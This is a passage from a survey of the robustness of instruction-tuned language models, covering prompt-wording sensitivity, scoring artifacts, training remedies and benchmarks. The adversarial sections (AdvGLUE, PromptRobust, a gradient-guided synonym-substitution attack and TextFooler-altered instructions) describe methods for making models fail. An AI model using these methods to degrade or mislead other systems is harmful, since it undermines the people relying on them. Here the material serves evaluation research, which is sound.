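T0's test prompts were new to the model, but they came from the same pool of contributors as its training prompts. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, collected new instructions from 36 graduate students in natural language processing. For each task, 12 students wrote the instruction they would give an instruction-tuned model, which produced 319 instructions in total. The main comparison used 20 of these for MMLU and ten for each of 14 tasks from BIG-bench Lite, a small subset of BIG-bench.

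Sun and colleagues compared these *unobserved* instructions with *observed* ones, which had appeared in the model's own tuning data. An observed instruction for classification might be "Pick one category for the following text", followed by the options. They tested three families of model: Flan-T5, T0 and Alpaca. The table gives the change in zero-shot accuracy, in percentage points, when new instructions replaced familiar ones:

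| Model | MMLU | BIG-bench question answering | BIG-bench, two labels | BIG-bench, several labels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 3B | −0.6 | −3.0 | −5.5 | −3.5 | −3.1 |
| Flan-T5 11B | −0.5 | −3.4 | −2.0 | −2.8 | −2.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | −2.2 | −3.3 | −1.4 | −15.7 | −5.6 |
| Alpaca 13B | −0.9 | −2.2 | −3.8 | −14.0 | −5.2 |
| T0++ 11B | +0.2 | +0.7 | −11.4 | −0.6 | −2.8 |

The average drop across the five models is 3.8 points, and the later conference version reports a statistically significant drop for every model except T0++. Both versions give larger drops in their text than in the results table. For Flan-T5 11B, for example, the introduction gives 6.9 points and the table gives 2.2.

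The model families differed greatly in which tasks they lost accuracy on, which the averages don't show. Flan-T5 lost a few points on every kind of BIG-bench task. Alpaca lost most on tasks with several labels, and without them its average drop would be about 2.3 points at either size. T0++ lost accuracy almost entirely on two-label tasks. The concentrated losses of Alpaca and T0++ suggest a specific failure, perhaps in the form of the answer, more than a general inability to handle new phrasing.

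Scores also varied more with new instructions. Across the four groups of tasks, the standard deviation for Flan-T5 and Alpaca rose from about 2 points with familiar instructions to about 5 with new ones. Part of this increase may come from how specific the instructions were, rather than how familiar. The familiar ones were general and were used for every task of a given type, whereas students wrote the new BIG-bench ones for particular tasks.

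Losses on writing tasks were just as uneven. Sun and colleagues measured summaries with ROUGE-2, which counts the word pairs a summary shares with a reference. With new instructions, Flan-T5 3B fell from 41.5 to 32.3 on CNN/DM, a set of news articles, but only from 36.1 to 35.7 on XSum, another news set. Translation scores fell by less than a point for both Flan-T5 3B and Alpaca 7B.

The performance gap between familiar and new instructions did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. Better pretraining did not help much either, since an Alpaca model built on Llama 2 was not markedly more robust than one built on the original LLaMA.

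### When a wrong instruction works better

In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues tested Flan-T5 11B on seven BIG-bench datasets with several kinds of instruction. For the task of identifying a sentence's language, one correct instruction that the model had not seen in training was "Given a sentence, select the correct language among the choices". A wrong instruction that it had seen in training asked it to name the category that four words belong to. On average over the datasets, the model performed better with familiar instructions for the wrong task than with correct but unfamiliar ones.

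The wrong instruction always required the same form of answer as the right one, so learning the answer format may explain part of this. The input also leaves little doubt about the task when it is a sentence followed by a list of languages. The model may have worked out the task from the input and used the instruction mainly as a sign that the situation was familiar.

Sun and colleagues measured how far the model's internal state with each new instruction was from its state with the nearest familiar one. For Flan-T5 11B, the average distance was 19.8 on MMLU, where accuracy fell by half a point, and 37.9 on BIG-bench question answering, where it fell by 3.4 points. MMLU's new instructions were general requests to answer a multiple-choice question, much like those in the training data, which would explain why accuracy fell so little. Across individual instructions, however, the relationship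 between distance and the drop in accuracy was weak and not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

### What solved examples do to sensitivity

If a model can infer the task from elsewhere in the prompt, the wording of the instruction should matter less. *Robustness of Learning from Task Instructions* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested this with T5 models tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions, damaging the definitions of new tasks and measuring exact match. The table gives results for tasks that ask whether a question can be answered and for inference tasks.

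| Definition in the prompt | Answerability, no examples | Answerability, two examples | Inference, no examples | Inference, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.8 | 63.6 | 40.1 | 46.6 |
| Without words such as "the" and "of" | 44.2 | 63.2 | 31.6 | 44.5 |
| With its words shuffled | 20.1 | 59.4 | 8.6 | 41.5 |
| Taken from another task | 2.4 | 53.3 | 1.2 | 28.3 |

Without examples, removing even minor words from the instructions lowered scores by 6 to 9 points. With two solved examples, the same change lowered scores by about 2 points or less. On answerability, scores were higher with two examples and a definition from the wrong task than with the correct definition alone.

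A model that still scores 53.3% with the wrong definition is relying mostly on the examples, so it may also fail to respond to intentional changes in the instruction. Examples are also less reliably helpful in other models. When Sun and colleagues added solved examples to their tests, the performance gap between familiar and new instructions shrank only slightly for most models, and the result depended heavily on which examples they chose.

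### Further tuning on a single task

Choi's experiments, published in August 2026, test whether ordinary tuning on a single task, rather than multitask instruction tuning, makes a newer model less sensitive to the wording of instructions. Each run started from a released model that had already been instruction-tuned and trained it on 10,000 examples of judging whether a passage answers a search query, all with the same instruction.

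Choi compared two training instructions, a short one and a longer one that defined relevance in detail. The tests used ten other wordings. For each query, the model ranked 100 passages, and the score measures how well it placed relevant passages near the top. These are the results for three sizes of Qwen3, with scores multiplied by 100:

| Model | Training instruction | Average score | Sensitivity | Worst wording |
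|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | None (before training) | 37.45 | 9.05 | 20.03 |
| 1.7B | Short | 52.44 | 2.65 | 48.01 |
| 1.7B | Detailed | 50.15 | 2.99 | 45.47 |
| 4B | None (before training) | 63.83 | 3.32 | 56.84 |
| 4B | Short | 72.40 | 1.43 | 69.91 |
| 4B | Detailed | 70.96 | 1.52 | 68.51 |
| 8B | None (before training) | 70.96 | 1.26 | 68.87 |
| 8B | Short | 74.05 | 0.86 | 72.68 |
| 8B | Detailed | 72.93 | 1.89 | 69.00 |

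In the two smaller models, training reduced sensitivity by 54% to 71%. Scores with the worst wording improved the most. After training with the short instruction, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored higher with its worst wording than it had with its best wording before training (47.54). Much of the reduction is probably because a model trained on the task no longer needs the instruction to explain it.

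At 8 billion parameters, sensitivity fell with the short training instruction and rose with the detailed one, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two instructions was statistically significant, with the detailed one leaving the model 1.03 points more sensitive (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.73). The detailed instruction still raised the average score by about 2 points, but the worst-case score barely changed.

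The dependence on the training instruction did not hold for every model of similar size. Gemma-2-9B had a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance, and Mistral-7B had no such difference. The two instructions differ in length and detail, so the experiment can't show which property mattered.

Before this extra training, larger Qwen3 models were much less sensitive than smaller ones, whereas size had not helped Flan-T5. Sun and colleagues compared familiar instructions with new ones, while Choi measured the spread among new ones. But Flan-T5's spread with new instructions did not shrink with size either, at 5.1 points with 3 billion parameters and 5.2 with 11 billion. The families also differ in pretraining, later training and test tasks, any of which could explain the contrast. Choi cites other comparisons of recent models in which larger models and those with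 supervised tuning tended to be less sensitive.

### Sensitivity that comes from the scoring

Some of the variation in scores between wordings may come from the scoring program rather than the model. A model that replies "the second option" may be right, but a program that looks for "B" will mark it wrong. If one wording encourages that style of reply more than another, the model will appear more sensitive to wording than it is.

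Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity arises in this way. They tested seven instruction-tuned models with 12 templates on each of six benchmarks. For multiple-choice questions, they first ranked the answer options by probability, the common method. They then had the models write their answers and used another model to judge whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning.

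The choice of method greatly affected how much Gemma-2-9B's accuracy varied across templates on ARC, the set of school science questions. With the ranking method, accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so with some templates the ranking method was evidently failing to measure what the model could do.

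Getting stable results doesn't always require a judge model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent gave results about as stable across wordings as the judge's.

Wording can also change which of several models appears best. Hua and colleagues measured this with *Spearman's rank correlation*, which compares the order of the models under two templates:

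$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_{m=1}^{M}d_m^2}{M(M^2-1)}$$

where

- $M$ is the number of models;
- $d_m$ is the difference between model $m$'s positions in the two rankings.

A value of 1 means the order is the same, and −1 means it is reversed. For four open models on ARC, the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 with the ranking method to 0.92 with the judge. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it rose from 0.15 to 0.50 for the same models, so the order was still far from stable.

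Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 on GPQA for all seven models, but this is not comparable with the figure of 0.15. Swapping two neighbouring models in the ranking lowers $\rho$ from 1 to 0.80 among four models, but only to 0.96 among seven. The three added models, which came from OpenAI and Google, may also have been easier to separate from the rest.

The most informative part of the study is a check by people. For each benchmark, they marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The table gives the share of questions on which the answer was right with every template or wrong with every template:

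| Benchmark | Same verdict with all 12 templates |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% |
| ARC | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 80% |
| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66% |
| GPQA | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

Hua and colleagues take this as evidence that wording has little effect on correctness. But on 27% of all questions, and nearly half of those in GPQA, at least one wording changed whether the answer was right. The models always chose the most probable token, so random sampling did not cause these changes.

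Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers because they cancel out. Suppose a model answers questions 1 to 60 of a 100-question test correctly with one wording and questions 21 to 80 with another. It scores 60% both times, but on 40 questions the wording determines whether it answers correctly. So although better scoring removes much of the apparent sensitivity of benchmark scores, a person asking one question can still get a right or wrong answer depending on how they phrase it.

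Ranking the options does not always exaggerate sensitivity. Choi trained Qwen3-8B to judge whether a product matches a shopping search, again with either of two training instructions. When the model wrote its answer, sensitivity rose from 1.21 points before training to 1.41 or 1.71 after, depending on the training instruction. When Choi ranked the two labels by probability, sensitivity went from 1.36 points to 1.19 or 1.38. Average accuracy was nearly the same under both methods, and more than 99.8% of the written answers used a valid label, so badly formatted answers cannot explain the difference.

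These changes are small, and Choi gives no confidence intervals for them. The test wordings also included the training instruction. With written answers, training on one instruction raised accuracy by 5.5 points for that wording and by an average of 1.1 points for the other nine. Some of the measured sensitivity therefore arises because the model does better on the instruction it was trained on, much as in the experiments by Sun and colleagues.

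Nobody has repeated those earlier experiments with a judge model, so it is uncertain how much of their 3.8-point average drop came from the scoring method. Alpaca's large losses on tasks with several labels would be good first results to recheck.

### Training a model to treat paraphrases alike

An obvious remedy is to train on paraphrases of each instruction. Sun and colleagues found that this was not enough, and proposed adding a penalty when a model responds differently to two wordings of the same request. They used GPT-4 to paraphrase a sample of about a thousand training items for each model, and minimised

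$$L=(1-\lambda)L_{\text{CE}}+\frac{\lambda}{N-1}\sum_{i\ne r}\sum_{j}\mathrm{KL}\left(\hat y_i^{(j)}\,\middle\|\,\hat y_r^{(j)}\right)$$

where

- $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss on the correct answer;
- $r$ is the original instruction and $i$ is one of its paraphrases, with $N$ wordings in all;
- $\hat y_i^{(j)}$ is the model's probability distribution over the token at position $j$ of the answer, given wording $i$;
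- $\mathrm{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ;
- $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

They used prompt tuning, so they left the model itself unchanged and trained only the numerical inputs placed before the text, called a *soft prompt*. These are the results on BIG-bench Lite, including versions that leave out parts of the method:

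| Training | Flan-T5 3B, familiar | Flan-T5 3B, new | Alpaca 7B, familiar | Alpaca 7B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1 | 51.9 | 47.6 | 42.9 |
| Whole model on paraphrases | 48.2 | 42.3 | 44.4 | 42.1 |
| Soft prompt on paraphrases | 55.9 | 52.1 | 47.5 | 43.0 |
| Soft prompt with the penalty | 55.9 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 46.6 |

The full method reduced the gap between familiar and new instructions from 4.2 points to 2.2 for Flan-T5 and from 4.7 to 1.3 for Alpaca. Training a soft prompt on paraphrases without the penalty had almost no effect, so the penalty was responsible for the gain. Retraining the whole model on so few examples harmed it, especially Flan-T5, perhaps by overwriting some of what it had learned from a much larger training mixture.

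The method may work by bringing the model's internal states for new and familiar instructions closer together, but this is less certain. In Flan-T5, the distance between these states shrank most on two-label tasks, where accuracy also rose most. On question answering, the distance grew slightly, but accuracy still improved a little.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Instruction Tuning*, act on the internal states directly. Their method rewards the model for having similar states when two prompts differ only in the wording of the instruction, and for having different states when the instruction is the same but the input and answer differ. The added loss is

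$$L_{\text{ctr}}=-\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)/c}}{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h^+)/c}+\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(h,h_j^-)/c}}$$

where

- $h$ is the model's state for the original instruction, input and answer;
- $h^+$ is its state when a paraphrase replaces the instruction;
- $h_j^-$ is its state for the same instruction with a different input and answer;
- $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction;
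- $c$ is a constant, here 0.05, that magnifies small differences in similarity.

With one contrasting example, the loss is about 0.13 when the similarity is 0.9 to the paraphrase and 0.8 to the contrasting example. The loss rises to 0.69 if both similarities are 0.8. Without contrasting examples, a model could satisfy the first requirement by producing the same state for every input.

Yan and colleagues trained Alpaca on 52,000 items from 25 FLAN datasets, each with an original and a paraphrased instruction. They tested it on ten language-understanding datasets, using clean instructions and versions with typos, replaced words, random strings at the end or unusual phrasing. Compared with ordinary tuning on the same data, the contrastive loss raised average accuracy by 2.5 points and reduced the standard deviation across wordings by 1.2 to 2.5 points, depending on the kind of change. The effect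 varied considerably between tasks:

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary tuning | Accuracy, contrastive | Standard deviation, ordinary tuning | Standard deviation, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 89.0 | 90.4 | 4.1 | 3.1 |
| Inference | 64.4 | 66.1 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Paraphrase detection | 63.0 | 68.5 | 11.0 | 5.9 |
| Grammar checking | 62.0 | 68.4 | 9.2 | 3.9 |

Ordinary tuning contributed more to stability than the contrastive loss did. Alpaca's standard deviation was between 16.9 and 19.0 points before this training, and ordinary tuning alone reduced it to 11 or less on every type of task. The model had trained on all the test tasks and only the wordings were new, so the large drop agrees with Choi's finding that small models become less sensitive to the wording of a task after training on it. These experiments did not test whether the contrastive loss also helps with tasks absent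 from training.

### Training on noisy instructions

An approach that takes fewer resources is to deliberately corrupt the training instructions so that the model can't depend on their exact words. Bai, Li and colleagues, in *Enhancing NLU in Large Language Models Using Adversarial Noisy Instruction Tuning*, combine this with small changes to the input's numerical representation. When they corrupted instructions by replacing random words, the combined method raised Llama-3-8B's score from 92.7 to 93.7 on a test of finding names in text, and from 48.8 to 50.6 on a test of extracting relations between scientific terms. These are gains in average performance, which may or may not come with a smaller spread across instruction wordings.

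Alajrami and colleagues tested the models they had tuned on clean and noisy instructions with noisy test instructions too. These are the scores when every test instruction was noisy:

| Model | MMLU, untuned | MMLU, clean tuning | MMLU, noisy tuning | BIG-Bench Hard, untuned | BIG-Bench Hard, clean tuning | BIG-Bench Hard, noisy tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 54.9 | 50.6 | 53.8 |
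| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.8 | 60.7 | 61.2 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 68.5 | 71.4 | 72.8 | 68.1 | 70.1 | 70.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 80.3 | 80.5 | 80.6 | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.8 |

Tuning on noisy instructions was at least as good as tuning on clean ones in every case, but the advantage was usually less than a point. The largest difference was for Qwen-2.5-7B on BIG-Bench Hard, where tuning on clean instructions made the model worse at handling noise than the untuned model, and tuning on noisy instructions recovered most of the loss.

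On MMLU, Llama-3.1-70B tuned on noisy instructions scored higher than the same model tuned on clean ones even when the test instructions were clean (78.6% vs. 78.1%), so only part of its advantage comes from lower sensitivity to noise. Switching from clean to noisy test instructions lowered its score by 5.8 points, compared with 6.7 points for the model tuned on clean instructions, a difference of about 0.9 points.

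The results on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, are hard to trust. The untuned Qwen-2.5-7B scored 79.9% with clean instructions, 12.5% when a quarter of the instructions were noisy, and 42.7% when all of them were. More noise should not make the problems easier, and the other models show the same pattern, so the scores were probably calculated incorrectly.

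## Altered and adversarial inputs

Even when the instruction is clear, a model can fail because someone has changed the material it applies to. A *perturbation* is a change to an input that should not change the right answer, such as a typo or a synonym. An *adversarial input* is one that a person or program has chosen or written because it makes a model fail. Researchers use "robustness" for performance on both, and for two other things.

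### Four meanings of robustness

| Property | What determines the change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance of noise | Chance | A program misspells half the words in a question, picked at random |
| Resistance to attack | A search for the model's mistakes | A program tries synonyms until a film review gets the wrong label |
| Success on trick questions | People trying to fool an earlier model | A writer invents an inference item that the earlier model gets wrong |
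| Recovery | The tester, while the model is writing | A program bans the word that the model was about to write |

A model can handle one of these kinds of input well without handling the others. A model that copes with typos may still be easy to attack, because random noise mostly changes words that don't affect the answer, while an attacker looks for the words that do. Trick questions and the altered mathematics problems that Munjal and colleagues used are new questions with their own answers, not perturbations.

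### Clean accuracy and loss under attack

A common measure of robustness is the share of a model's score that it loses when the inputs change:

$$D=\frac{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{alt}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}$$

where

- $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score on the original inputs;
- $s_{\text{alt}}$ is the score on the altered ones.

Instruction tuning can raise both scores and still increase the share lost, as in this invented example:

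| Model | Clean score | Score under attack | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 80 | 60 | 25% |
| Tuned | 90 | 63 | 30% |

The tuned model is the better choice where attacks are expected, because it gets more answers right than the untuned model with or without attacks. But tuning has not made the model's correct answers more stable, since a larger share of them become wrong under attack.

The share of accuracy lost under attack can also make a useless model look robust. A model that labels every film review "positive" scores about 50% and loses no accuracy under attack, because no change to the review affects its answer.

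Hossen and Hei (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models for Code*, used GPT-4 to add one to three lines of misleading code or comments to programming problems. Open models lost 12% to 34% of their scores and commercial models lost 3% to 24%. The study tested only instruction-tuned models, so it can't show whether tuning made them more or less robust to these changes.

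### Random noise

Kodavali and Singh (2026), in *LANTERN*, tested base and tuned versions of several models and report that the tuned versions were more resilient. They base this conclusion on a test that changed what the prompt asked for, for example by forbidding semicolons instead of commas. Success on that test shows that a model can follow a new requirement, but not that it can tolerate noise.

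Their tests with noise give no general advantage to tuned models. These are zero-shot scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, before and after a program put typos in half the words of each question:

| Model | Base, clean | Base, typos | Base, share lost | Tuned, clean | Tuned, typos | Tuned, share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.6 | 44.6 | 10.1% | 56.9 | 52.3 | 8.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 61.8 | 58.3 | 5.5% | 50.2 | 43.6 | 13.1% |
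| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.4 | 57.7 | 9.1% | 68.0 | 60.9 | 10.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.1 | 52.7 | 10.9% | 59.6 | 53.9 | 9.6% |

The tuned version lost a smaller share than the base version in two pairs and a larger share in the other two. The same split appeared when the program doubled or deleted letters instead. On average, typos lowered the base models' scores by 5.2 points and the tuned models' scores by 6.0. Most differences within pairs are small, and repeating the MMLU tests with other random changes moved scores by up to about a point. Only Gemma-7B shows a large difference, and its tuned version also did much worse on clean questions.

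Some of the other results are unreliable. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the base Gemma-2-2B scored 7.4% on clean questions and 22.2% with typos in a tenth of the words. Typos should not triple a score, and guessing would give about 10%, so the clean run was probably faulty. Kodavali and Singh count the result as robustness.

A much larger drop came from replacing the correct option with "None of these". On MMLU, the base Llama-3.1-8B fell from 63.4% to 5.4%, and the tuned version fell from 68.0% to 14.8%. Both scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so they must have been biased against the new option. Tuned versions scored higher than base versions in three of the four pairs, but this test changes the correct answer, so it doesn't measure robustness to noise.

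### Searching for damaging changes

Few researchers have attacked the same model before and after instruction tuning. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, did so with T5 and Flan-T5, the version tuned on the Flan Collection. They first trained both on IMDB, the set of film reviews, and then attacked each model in four steps:

1. Calculate how a small change in each word's numerical representation would affect the model's loss, and pick an influential word.
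2. List possible replacements whose representations are close to the original word's.
3. Choose the replacement that moves the input furthest along the direction in which the loss changes fastest.
4. Repeat with the altered text.

These are the results for the four smaller sizes, with all scores as percentages:

| Parameters | T5, clean | T5, attacked | T5, share lost | Flan-T5, clean | Flan-T5, attacked | Flan-T5, share lost |
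|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 84.8 | 12.6 | 84.9% | 84.5 | 8.8 | 89.7% |
| 220 million | 80.1 | 4.4 | 94.6% | 87.8 | 10.0 | 88.6% |
| 770 million | 90.5 | 15.4 | 83.1% | 91.4 | 11.7 | 87.3% |
| 3 billion | 91.5 | 32.6 | 64.4% | 92.3 | 23.3 | 74.9% |

At 3 billion parameters, Flan-T5 scored slightly better than T5 on clean reviews but 9 points worse under attack. Flan-T5 also lost a larger share of its score than T5 did at two of the other three sizes. The results for 11 billion parameters are unusable because the same figures appear under T5 in one table and under Flan-T5 in another.

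Yang and colleagues suggest that Flan-T5 was more vulnerable because its tuning data included datasets similar to IMDB. If a model has learned more about which words express an opinion, it may be easier for an attacker to find which words to replace. They did not test this explanation, for instance by removing sentiment data from the tuning mixture.

The differences may not be reliable. T5's score under attack varied erratically with size on other datasets. On SST-2, it fell from 24.2% at 60 million parameters to 5.3% at 770 million, then rose to 15.6% at 3 billion. Since model size can change the score by 10 points or more, a 9-point gap between two models is weak evidence about instruction tuning.

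The attacks also didn't always preserve the meaning. In one review, "Waitress messed up 2 orders" became "Waitress eventhough up 2 orders". A model that misreads such a sentence may be failing at something a person couldn't do either.

### AdvGLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, tried to solve this problem by having people check the altered texts. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, covers five tasks from the GLUE collection: sentiment, paraphrase detection and three kinds of inference. They used 14 attack methods, some of which change words (such as "foolish" to "fo01ish"), some restructure sentences, and some add irrelevant text, such as a random web link. The benchmark also includes examples that people wrote by hand.

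About 90% of the adversarial examples that most automatic methods produced for AdvGLUE either changed the meaning of the original text or misled human annotators. Attack studies that don't have people check their examples may therefore greatly exaggerate how fragile models are. The examples that passed the check were still very difficult for models of the time. ELECTRA, a language model from 2020, averaged 93.2 on GLUE and 41.7 on AdvGLUE.

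AdvGLUE has a fixed set of items, so it takes little compute to use, but this limits what it can measure. Wang, Xu and colleagues searched for word-level changes that caused mistakes in BERT and RoBERTa, two older families of encoder models, and kept only those that fooled all three of their target models. They did not target T5 or Flan-T5, so a good score from either could mean that it resists attacks in general, or only that its weaknesses differ from BERT's.

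Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, tested Flan-T5 zero-shot on part of AdvGLUE and on the third round of ANLI, an inference dataset that people wrote to make models fail. Their "attack success rate" works like an error rate, so lower is better. In QNLI, one of the inference tasks, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. GPT-J and BLOOM had no instruction tuning.

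| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| GPT-J | 48.7 | 59.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| BLOOM | 48.7 | 59.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| Flan-T5 | 40.5 | 59.0 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 68.6 |
| ChatGPT | 39.9 | 18.0 | 32.2 | 34.5 | 24.7 | 55.3 |

The table does not support Wang, Hu and colleagues' view that Flan-T5's performance, which was about as good as that of much larger models, is a sign that instruction tuning works. GPT-J and BLOOM have identical error rates in every column, and Flan-T5 matches both on QQP, QNLI and RTE. The most likely explanation is that each model gave the same label to every item on those tasks, in which case the test did not measure their abilities.

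The Flan Collection includes ANLI, QNLI and RTE, so Flan-T5 should do better than chance on them. In another study, a 0.8-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model scored about 85% on ordinary items from QQP, QNLI and RTE. Flan-T5's low scores on the adversarial items are therefore more likely due to the prompts or the scoring than to the adversarial changes.

A report is more informative if it gives clean and adversarial scores side by side, as *DecodingTrust* (2023) does for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *DecodingTrust* also reports how often a model gives an answer that the prompt does not allow, which helps separate wrong judgements from badly formatted replies.

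### Attacks on the instruction

Flan-T5's scores on unaltered prompts come from *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark originally called PromptBench. Its attacks leave the test items as they are and search for changes to the instruction that lower the score over a whole dataset. One attack turned "calculate the answer" into "calculate the address". Replacing words was the most damaging method, with average losses of 31% and 33% for the two programs that used it. Adding irrelevant text to the end of the instruction lowered scores by only 11% to 12%.

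The table gives clean scores on MNLI, an inference dataset, and the share lost under attack:

| Model | MNLI, clean | MNLI, share lost | All datasets, share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 0.8 billion parameters | 81.4 | 8% | 13% |
| Flan-UL2, 20 billion | 83.5 | 6% | 8% |
| ChatGPT | 76.7 | 13% | 18% |
| Llama-2-13B, chat version | 57.3 | 32% | 51% |
| Vicuna-13B | 12.9 | 67% | 69% |

The averages cover 13 datasets for the first three models and nine for Llama-2 and Vicuna. Zhu and colleagues suggest that large-scale supervised tuning made the two Flan models robust. However, both had trained on some of the test tasks, including QNLI and RTE, so they may hardly have needed the instruction. Sun and colleagues found that Flan-T5 can also do well when given a familiar instruction for the wrong task.

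The benchmark can't show whether instruction tuning helped, because every model in the main results was tuned. The researchers began with nine models but dropped GPT-NeoX and Cerebras-GPT, which had no instruction tuning, because both did badly even with the original instructions. GPT-NeoX, for example, scored 0% on MNLI, so an attack could not lower its score.

In a smaller experiment on SST-2, the chat version of Llama-2-7B did better under attack than its base model. However, the chat version was also trained on human preferences, which could explain the difference.

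Altering the instruction can lower a model's score far more than altering the item. GPT-4 averaged 81.5% on ordinary items from the five AdvGLUE tasks and 66.9% on adversarial ones. When TextFooler, a program that swaps in synonyms, was also used to alter the instruction, the average fell to 10.7%. On SST-2 the score was 2.0%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so GPT-4 had probably stopped giving usable labels. The altered instructions came from attacks on ChatGPT, because searching for them against GPT-4 directly was too expensive. A direct search might have lowered GPT-4's scores even further.

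### Questions written to fool other models

The best-known adversarial test of FLAN and T0 is ANLI, a set of natural language inference items written in three rounds. In the first round, people wrote items to fool the strongest available model. ANLI's developers then trained a stronger model on those items, and the writers tried to fool that model in the next round. FLAN, which had not trained on any inference data, beat its base model by about 8 points on the first round.

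FLAN's gain on ANLI might show better inference rather than greater robustness. ANLI's annotators were looking for mistakes by the models of their time, which did not include FLAN or T0. For these newer models, ANLI is mainly a hard inference test.

Instruction tuning also improved scores on ordinary inference items. Wei and colleagues found that zero-shot FLAN beat few-shot GPT-3 by a large margin on RTE, which was not written to defeat a model, as well as on ANLI. T0 improved on its base model on every held-out dataset, both ordinary and adversarial. The ANLI results therefore fit a general improvement in inference and are not separate evidence of robustness to trick questions.

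Testing FLAN's robustness to trick questions would require new questions. Writers could try to fool FLAN and its base model separately, with the same time and pay. If they needed more attempts to fool FLAN than the base model, using questions of similar difficulty for people, that would be evidence of robustness.

### Blocking the words a model prefers

The strongest recent results in favour of tuned models come from a test that leaves the input unchanged and restricts the model's output. In *Decoding-Level Taboo*, Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026) banned the model's most probable next token whenever it would start a new word, so the model had to use its next choice. Stronger versions banned the top two, four or eight tokens. The model could finish each word freely, and the rule often did not apply to numerals.

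The researchers measured how unwelcome each replacement was with the *injected surprisal*:

$$\Delta S=\log_2\frac{p(x^{\text{nom}})}{p(x^{*})}$$

where

- $x^{\text{nom}}$ is the token the model would have written, and $p$ is the probability it assigned before the ban;
- $x^{*}$ is the token it wrote instead.

If the preferred word has a probability of 0.8 and the replacement 0.1, the injected surprisal is $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits.

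They then counted how many of the questions a model had originally answered correctly it still got right. These are the percentages for GSM8K, the mathematical word problems, when the program banned only the top token:

| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 48 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15 | 45 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25 | 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 16 |

Tuning produced large gains in three families and almost none in Llama-3.1-8B. A lighter disturbance cannot explain the gains, because injected surprisal was higher in those three families' tuned models than in their base models. The scoring program cannot explain them either, because its grades matched a judge model's on every disturbed GSM8K answer checked.

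The benefit depended on the task. On TriviaQA, base and tuned versions differed little in any family. The MMLU results are hard to interpret because the answer is a single letter, so the ban often blocked the answer itself. On HumanEval, the programming test, nearly every model's score fell to zero, since a program that needs the word "return" can't use a synonym.

Kamijo and colleagues conclude that tuning teaches models to rebuild a line of reasoning when they can't use their preferred words. When Llama-3.1-8B failed, it repeated itself or never reached a final answer more often than it made just one arithmetic mistake, which was rare. Tuned models may instead be better at finishing a solution, perhaps because they were trained on more worked mathematics. That would also explain why tuning helped so little on trivia.

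Larger models usually recovered better, but the trend was uneven. Among the base Qwen2.5 models, 23% of answers survived at 3 billion parameters, 8% at 7 billion, 59% at 32 billion and 39% at 72 billion. In the tuned 32-billion-parameter model, 93% survived. Tuning also helped Llama-3.1-70B, which kept 75% of its normal accuracy under the ban, compared with 36% for the base version, although this was a single run on 100 questions. The lack of benefit at 8 billion parameters therefore does not hold across the whole Llama family.

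These results don't show that tuned models resist typos or attacks, because the ban changes what a model writes, whereas a typo in a question changes what it reads. Tuning can also affect recovery from the ban and resistance to typos differently. It hardly changed Llama-3.1-8B's recovery and slightly increased its loss from typos. Gemma-3-12B recovered far better after tuning, while the older Gemma-7B became more sensitive to typos.

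### Isolating the effect of instruction tuning

In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2021), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues found that the choice of tasks affects the robustness of computer vision models, and that adding tasks without choosing them carefully can give a false sense of robustness. Because their result concerns images, it doesn't settle whether training on many tasks protects language models. It might, since a change that fools a model on one task may not fool it on others, but a large number of training tasks is not evidence of robustness.

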